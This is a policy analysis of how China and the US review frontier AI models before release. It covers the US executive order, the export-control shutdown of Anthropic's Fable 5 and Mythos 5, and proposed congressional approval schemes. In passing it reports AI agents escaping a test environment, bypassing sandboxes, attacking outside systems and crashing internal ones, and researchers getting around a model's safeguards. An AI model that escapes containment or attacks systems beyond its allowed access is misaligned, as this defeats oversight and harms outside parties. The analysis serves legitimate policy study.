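A licensing system can therefore be strict and still miss catastrophic risks. China's regulator can keep a service off the market, which no official can do under the Illinois Act, but it uses that power against a list of mostly political, social and commercial harms. A government that wanted to license models for catastrophic risk could copy the filing procedure but would need very different tests.

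### Research, in-house use and open models

The filing duty does not usually apply to internal research or to systems used only by a company's employees, as Sabio notes. Models can do harm at that stage, as the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of summer 2026 showed, and nothing suggests that Chinese models are different. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a closed environment where the British institute was testing it, The Standard reports. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on September 1 about frontier models that bypass such environments and attack real systems.

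If a Chinese company's AI agent attacked an outside company, the authorities might learn of it quickly, but the public might never hear of it. Under rules issued in September 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that these rules do not require public disclosure and that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. The laboratories' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access or crashed internal systems, but none reports an attack on an outside company. Without independent evaluators or public incident reports, outsiders cannot tell whether no such attack has occurred or companies have kept it quiet.

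Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create another gap, and many leading Chinese developers release them. A company that files a chatbot must show that it gives acceptable answers, but someone abroad can download the same model, train it to behave differently, and run it without the developer's filters. That person does not have to file, because the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

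Ethics rules may eventually cover some research that the filing system does not. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies published draft measures that would require certain AI projects to undergo a second review by experts after passing an initial one. The list of projects includes research and development on highly autonomous decision-making systems, and officials could add to it, according to Mondaq. Such a review could happen before a model existed, far earlier than filing, but experts at that stage would have only a research plan to examine.

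## The US executive's voluntary tests backed by export controls

The United States has no equivalent of the published list of risks and fixed pass marks used in China's filing system, and no federal law requires a developer to have a model evaluated or to ask permission before releasing it. Yet in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of a third. It relied on voluntary agreements, an executive order and a power Congress had granted for controlling exports.

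### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may join the evaluations.

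CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. If all came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. That may be enough for major releases but not for every update by five developers. The announcement gives no figures for staff or budget and describes no power to delay a release. The agreements are meant to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements".

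### The executive order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

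Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. A developer that planned to supply banks and power companies on October 1 could give officials access from September 1, and the public might get the model in mid-October. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered officials three days would still be within the order's terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed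 up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, and the order cites no statute that provides it. But another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

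### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. His letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for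 everyone that evening.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had used export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

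The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. If officials did approve Fable 5, their testers either missed the weakness or considered it minor. Outside researchers had reported it by the model's third day on the market, so models still need testing after release even if they were tested before.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations on June 26. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, so the government had used a dispute about two models to gain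 a say over later ones.

### How an export order can stop an online release

Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical information that a company sends abroad. US rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by sending it a private "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic applied the same method to a model that people use over the internet.

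Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS, the department's export-control bureau, require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

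Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export of the model. This is doubtful, because a user who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that it explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 which say that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

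The government could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which they ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. But BIS's deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Distillation would also be a better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off a Canadian who asks ten questions a day. The regulation on military intelligence fits equally poorly because it applies to particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

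The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but it worked as a release ban because Anthropic could not separate American users from everyone else within 90 minutes. A developer that had already checked every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans, so the government's power to block a release this way may weaken as identity checks improve. But a large developer would still lose its foreign customers and have to keep the model from its foreign staff. Export controls therefore restrict some internal use, which many evaluation rules do not.

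An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in federal court on June 23. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left little for a judge to decide. Even an order with a weak legal basis can succeed, because a developer that is losing sales has good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a ruling.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned a general release but limited the launch at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

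The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day. No public order compelled the 13-day delay. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### What triggers a review under the unpublished framework

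Officials went through the voluntary framework with developers at the White House on August 4 but said they would not publish it. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

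Unlike the 10^26 threshold, a trigger based on capability can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But the order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus might score poorly on them, and the public cannot tell whether officials would still treat it as covered.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. A review timed to release does little about incidents during internal use, such as the Hugging Face attack.

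The framework excludes open models altogether. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. He is right, because the process depends on cooperation with American companies, but this exclusion limits how much a delay can improve safety. Delaying an American model for a month does little to stop attackers if a foreign developer has already published the weights of a model with similar hacking skills.

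### Who evaluates, and with what access

The order puts the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of developing the tests and the framework. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Axios reports that officials from several offices will carry out the reviews. The order sets no qualifications for them and does not provide for private evaluators.

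Government evaluators do not depend on fees from the developer, so they avoid the main conflict of interest in the Illinois audit. They can have other conflicts, though. An intelligence agency may want to use the hacking abilities it is testing, and a government that buys AI services may be reluctant to delay a model it wants. The order has no rules to keep evaluators independent in these cases.

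The order also leaves the depth of access to be agreed. It gives officials "access" to a model, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but does not mention weights, internal activity, company documents or interviews. The leaked framework is more specific about security, with models kept in high-security environments and detailed logs of who uses them. These precautions protect the developer's secrets but do not guarantee that evaluators see enough to assess the model.

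### The standard for release and the right of appeal

No published document states what result would make a model safe enough to release, so if officials told a developer that its model was too dangerous, the developer could not check their decision against a public rule. The order sets no deadline for officials to reach a conclusion and no procedure for appeal. It also states that it creates no right that a company could enforce against the government.

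The order allows officials to share benchmark results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn why its model caused concern, though its customers and competitors would normally learn nothing about the results.

In August the legal advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the programme's legal authority. The group sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In a letter dated October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

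The government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which includes the seven-page framework, dated July 31. The only document the government pointed to on the programme's legal authority was a May 24 draft of the executive order, which it also withheld.

The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release. The earliest dates from June 25, so officials were already deciding who could have early access five weeks before the framework was finished. The government says it is withholding these messages because the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

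Some secrecy is justified, because published test questions could show attackers which weaknesses interest the NSA, and developers could train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping such tests classified while publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Officials could also safely publish the evaluators' qualifications and an appeal procedure.

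### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor must also assess them. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that staff fix any problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

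The accord covers some risks that the June order leaves out. It applies during training, so an auditor could examine a model before anyone plans to release it, and its controls are meant to stop models from breaking into outside systems. The external auditor would judge whether a developer's controls work, not just check its paperwork. But the accord does not clearly call for an adequacy assessment.

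The accord also has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026). A company could choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor saw and still say it had honoured the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

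### Is it a licensing system?

The administration describes its review process as voluntary, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defends that description. Developers had already begun giving trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The institute argues that the order makes this practice more consistent and lets the government learn of new capabilities earlier.

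Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the programme is voluntary "in name only", because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence, but says that after the order against Anthropic every developer knows what may happen if it refuses a request. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare.

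Conner's think tank is liberal and often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which has conservative roots, had already reached a similar conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

The launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the voluntary system comes close to licensing in practice for the few developers whose models the government considers dangerous. OpenAI delayed the model's general release because officials asked it to, and went ahead once they agreed. Companies also submit lists of customers for officials to clear.

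Unlike a licensing system, this arrangement places no legal duty on developers to apply, and a developer whose models attract no official attention can release them freely. Approval also gives a developer little protection. If the Miami Herald's source is right, Anthropic obtained the government's approval for Fable 5 and had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it. A licensing law would normally limit the grounds for revoking a licence and give its holder a chance to object.

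### Speed, expertise and political discretion

The case for such a system is clearest in an emergency. Lutnick's order took effect within hours, faster than a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act normally could. The June order also stopped a release, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. The NSA may know about unpatched weaknesses in power grids or military networks that no private evaluator could lawfully see, so its staff may be better able to judge whether a model's hacking skills would matter in a real attack.

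But acting quickly made mistakes more likely. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action against Anthropic and were not required to. A short consultation with CAISI, which had a testing agreement with Anthropic, could have shown whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on the market. The government could also have blocked access for a few days while it checked, instead of issuing an order that lasted "until further notice".

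The framework puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories absent from the August meeting cannot see which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. A start-up might spend months preparing a release without knowing whether officials expect to see the model first, while established developers can ask the officials they already deal with.

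Secret standards also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and withholds it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but recent events give some basis for concern about retaliation. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court over this when the Commerce Department acted against the company's models. The security concern about Fable 5 may have been genuine, but without published reasons neither Anthropic nor the public could rule out a political motive.

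Semafor's less troubling explanation for the secrecy is that officials have not yet worked out a standard to publish. If so, the dangers of discretion remain, because developers still cannot know what will satisfy officials. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The executive would keep most of its speed, because a judge could review an order after it took effect. But Congress would have to pass a law to allow this, just as it would have to pass the bills that make government approval a condition of release.

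## Proposals for government approval before release

Congress first heard serious proposals to license AI models in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licences for highly capable models. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models.

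None of these proposals became law. Critics suspected the market leaders of wanting to shut out smaller rivals, and the dangers were still mostly predictions. In July 2023, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, urged senators to set policy for where the technology would be in two or three years. In 2026 he wrote that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of missing the real dangers, so Anthropic had campaigned for transparency rules instead. Altman changed position more sharply, warning senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

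### A testing programme in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already have classified computers and staff with security clearances.

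The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause serious incidents. Its testers would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and their attempts to break a model's safeguards would have to at least match those the model is likely to face in real use. Independent outsiders would carry out classified assessments where feasible. The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures evaluated.

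Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary any material requested for running the programme. This could include the model's code, training data and weights, and details of its architecture and training. Of the evaluators described so far, only the European Commission has a comparably explicit right to see a model's weights.

Under S. 2938, no one could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. Anyone who refused to cooperate, or deployed anyway, would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The FRONTIER Act sets $1 million a day as the maximum for most violations. A year of refusal under S. 2938 would cost at least $365 million, or about 1.8% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

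The ban on deployment does not cover models kept in-house, but the duty to take part and the fine for refusing both apply as soon as a company takes steps to start a training run. The Secretary could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model but could not stop the developer's staff from using it.

### Does S. 2938 require approval?

The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but it sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary no express power to refuse a release. If the programme reported that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the developer could still release it the next day without breaking this law. The developer might not even have to wait for the report, because the bill sets no deadline for testing and doesn't require the evaluation to be finished before release.

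A Secretary who wanted to stop a release could argue that a developer has not "participated" until the tests are complete, since the bill does not define the word. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, and the developer could not lawfully deploy until it complied. This would amount to a veto with no published standard, time limit or special procedure for appeal. Developers would face uncertainty much like Anthropic's when the Commerce Department used export controls against it in June 2026.

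S. 2938 leaves the question of approval to a later Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including certification and licensing requirements drawing on the test results. If the programme took its full 90 days to start, the recommendation would be based on at most nine months of testing. The Secretary would update the recommendation every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

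It makes sense to collect evidence before choosing a pass mark, but an alarming result would have no legal consequence until Congress acted on the recommendation. A short amendment could fix much of this by letting the Secretary delay a release for, say, 30 days after a severe finding and ask a court to extend the delay.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. It would require an evaluation by CAISI before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response.

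The blueprint calls for a statutory deadline but does not propose its length. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan concludes that the compulsory evaluation would work more like a well-funded government test team attached to a disclosure rule. Khan thinks this is workable for most purposes but weakest for catastrophic risks, because neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

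OpenAI argues that a single gatekeeper would be worse than several sources of expertise, and that reviews should not discourage developers from improving models in small steps. Both arguments are reasonable, though they also suit a company that wants to keep control of its release dates. The blueprint is stronger than S. 2938 on publishing test results, which S. 2938 does not require anyone to do.

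### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

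An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay has no equivalent step, so a model could go on sale before any outsider had assessed it. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator "regularly", starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might be almost six months old.

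The framework offers several options for blocking dangerous models. Under one, an agency could act if a required report or evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked sufficient time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In either case, the agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

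Letting the agency act when an evaluator has had too little time or access is a good idea, because otherwise a developer could give its evaluator three days and rely on the clean report that followed. The suggestion that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk is more doubtful. If intelligence officials knew that a model could exploit an unpatched weakness in the power grid, but the private evaluator did not, the agency could do nothing until someone told the evaluator.

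The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was narrower. A federal judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's June framework had required a "significant" rather than imminent risk and also covered automated research.

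The October draft would also bar every other federal body from suspending a model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this clause after the Commerce Department's order in June, although it would protect competitors too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, other safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it.

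### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed much stronger powers. Regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability levels that a model could not exceed without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no values for them.

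The plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model is ready before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which would otherwise end automatically. The wait would not, by itself, delay the model's release.

Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so a compulsory slowdown would impose on its competitors some of the restraint it has already chosen. The company was also preparing to go public when the essay appeared, and investors might welcome a rule that stops rivals from overtaking it during the delay. These interests are a reason to have someone other than the companies set the thresholds, though they do not make the proposal wrong.

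Amodei still opposes a general pause. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, considers slower development insufficient and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed such a ban. An approval system would not satisfy them because it assumes that some version of every model could be safe enough to release.

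### Plans with less detail

Three senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based mainly on Senate aides. The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

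Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter critical of such reviews. His Stop Rogue AI Act is a separate proposal that would have the government write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It is unclear from Gottheimer's reported position whether the reviewer could refuse a model, and without that power a mandatory review would not amount to approval.

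Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded standards body, with participation voluntary at first and mandatory later. US stockbrokers already work under a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which its members fund and a federal agency supervises. Industry money could pay for better staff than CAISI can afford, but Google would presumably be among the largest contributors to a body that judged Google's models. While participation remained voluntary, a developer could release a model without waiting for the body's opinion.

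*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, makes the clearest case for a true approval decision. Under its proposal, CAISI or a licensed private evaluator would have to determine whether each new frontier model was safe before it launched, and a model that failed could not be released.

A compulsory review that keeps failed models off the market is a veto, at least when CAISI carries it out, although Sexton also writes that the goal is not to give the government a "standing veto" over models. Sexton's better argument is that a statute would be more predictable than the veto the government already exercises through export controls.

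### When the reviewer runs out of time

An approval law must specify what happens if the reviewer has not finished by the deadline. Most of these proposals would let the model go ahead:

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what ground | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Energy Secretary, indirectly | The developer has not taken part or supplied material | Release can probably go ahead |
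| OpenAI's blueprint | No one | None | Release can go ahead after the deadline |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A missing or poor evaluation, or a significant catastrophic risk | Release can go ahead unless a required report is overdue |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | An imminent catastrophic risk | Release can go ahead |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | The model is judged unsafe | Not yet public |
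| Gottheimer's plan | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public |
| Sexton's proposal | CAISI or a licensed evaluator | The model is not safe to release | Release waits |

Suppose an agency can finish four reviews a quarter, the law gives it one quarter to finish each review, and seven developers submit models on January 1. If developers may release their models when the agency misses its deadline, as in OpenAI's blueprint, three models are released on April 1 without a finished review. If seven more arrive every quarter, 12 of the year's 28 models are released without one. A developer with something to hide could also submit its model when it expected the agency to be busy.

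If the agency's silence counts as refusal, the three models wait, and developers submit seven more in April. By the end of the year, the agency has a backlog of 12 models, or nine months of work. A model submitted the following January would wait until October for its review to begin, and its developer might have built a better one by then. The shortage of reviewers would limit AI development far more than the safety standard did.

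Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. At four reviews a quarter, the agency finishes one about every 23 days, so a 30-day extension would cover only one of the three late models. Covering all three would take about 70 days, while the agency fell behind on the next group. If seven models arrive every quarter, no extension can clear the backlog, and the agency needs 75% more capacity.

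More money would help, since CAISI's budget is only $15 million a year and Sexton wants at least $100 million. But Khan expects the main constraint to be a shortage of experts, whom companies can pay far more. A new agency would probably miss deadlines in its first years even with generous funding.

Different defaults for different models would be better. If two of the seven models were new flagships and five were minor updates, the agency could review both flagships first and then two of the updates. Developers could release the other three updates at the deadline if they showed that these were no more capable than versions the agency had already reviewed. A flagship would have to wait for its review, but the agency would need a court order to hold it past a fixed limit. The agency would also need published rules for the order of reviews, so that officials could not move a favoured company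 to the front.

### The cost of delay

Frontier developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Sexton notes that some of its decisions have taken decades. Delay also has a safety drawback, because a model that helps an attacker find a software flaw can also help a bank fix it.

Amodei complains in the June essay that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulatory review, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. This is consistent with his support for government approval of AI models, since a drug mainly endangers its users, but it shows that even a supporter of approval for AI expects regulators to become too slow.

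Staged release could reduce the drawbacks of requiring approval. Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to a model, as under the June executive order. Decisions to block a model would also expire after a set time unless the agency justified renewing them. The expiry would limit the damage from a mistaken refusal, though a three-month ban could still erase most of a developer's lead over a competitor.

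### Capture by large firms

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amuse on X argues that a shortage of reviewers can have the same effect as a ban, and asks whether a new company could meet its obligations before running out of money.

Suppose a start-up has $300 million and spends $30 million a month. A nine-month wait for approval would use up $270 million before the company earned anything from its new model. A competitor with $20 billion in annual revenue could keep selling its existing models during the wait and be little affected by the cost of the review.

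Supporters of approval reply that the rules can exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The start-up in the example might be exempt, because it spends $360 million a year in total. S. 2938 has no such exemption. Khan adds that thresholds only postpone the problem, because a growing company must still pay for its first review when it crosses them.

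Large firms could also influence the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop methods with the companies it evaluates, and a developer could favour tests that its own models pass easily. But excluding the companies would also exclude much of the available expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final wording to the public body. These steps are a good minimum, and a law could require them at little cost.

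### The evidence for a pass mark

The FAA's standards rest on decades of accident records and tests of physical parts. Under its guidance, a failure that would destroy a large airliner is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI regulators have no comparable record. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's blueprint depends on measuring both.

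Testing alone can't prove that a serious failure is very rare. If testers make *n* independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a failure. Even that result would apply only to requests like the ones they tried, and an attacker looks for requests that no one has tested.

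A regulator can refuse a model that clearly fails testing, even if testing can't prove other models safe. If testers bypass a model's safeguards in an afternoon and get reliable instructions for a biological weapon, uncertainty about rare failures hardly matters to the decision. A new approval system could start by refusing such models and those whose evaluators had too little time or access. It would miss some dangerous models, but its refusals would be easier to defend than if it required proof of safety.

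A pass would then mean only that testers had found no serious problem. Sexton describes clearance as an assessment, not a scientific fact, and wants evaluation to continue after release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Amodei's view that competent safety work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to acceptable levels. If he is right, an approval system could give the public false confidence in models that no company knows how to make safe.

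### Free-speech limits on prior approval

US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a rule that requires government permission before someone may speak or publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a state censor. The Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and that to stop a film it must go to court and bear the burden of proof. If the same standard applied to AI models, a rule that blocked a release indefinitely when the government didn't respond would be hard to defend in court.

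Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment limits the government's power to require approval before a model is released. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, holding that an export-licence requirement for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because people cannot read them to learn an idea. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

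The government could argue that it regulates what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the opinions it expresses. This argument would be strong for a test of hacking ability but weak for one that penalised a model's political answers, as China's test does. A law would also be easier to defend in court if it set a firm deadline, required written reasons and gave quick access to a judge. Anthropic's October draft would be the easiest to defend, because a judge makes the decision. Sexton's proposal would need a fixed limit on how long it could delay a model's release.

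### Open-weight models

The government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. But the power Amodei proposes to "reverse" a release would be useless for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights. This strengthens the case for review before release, when the harm from such a model can still be prevented.

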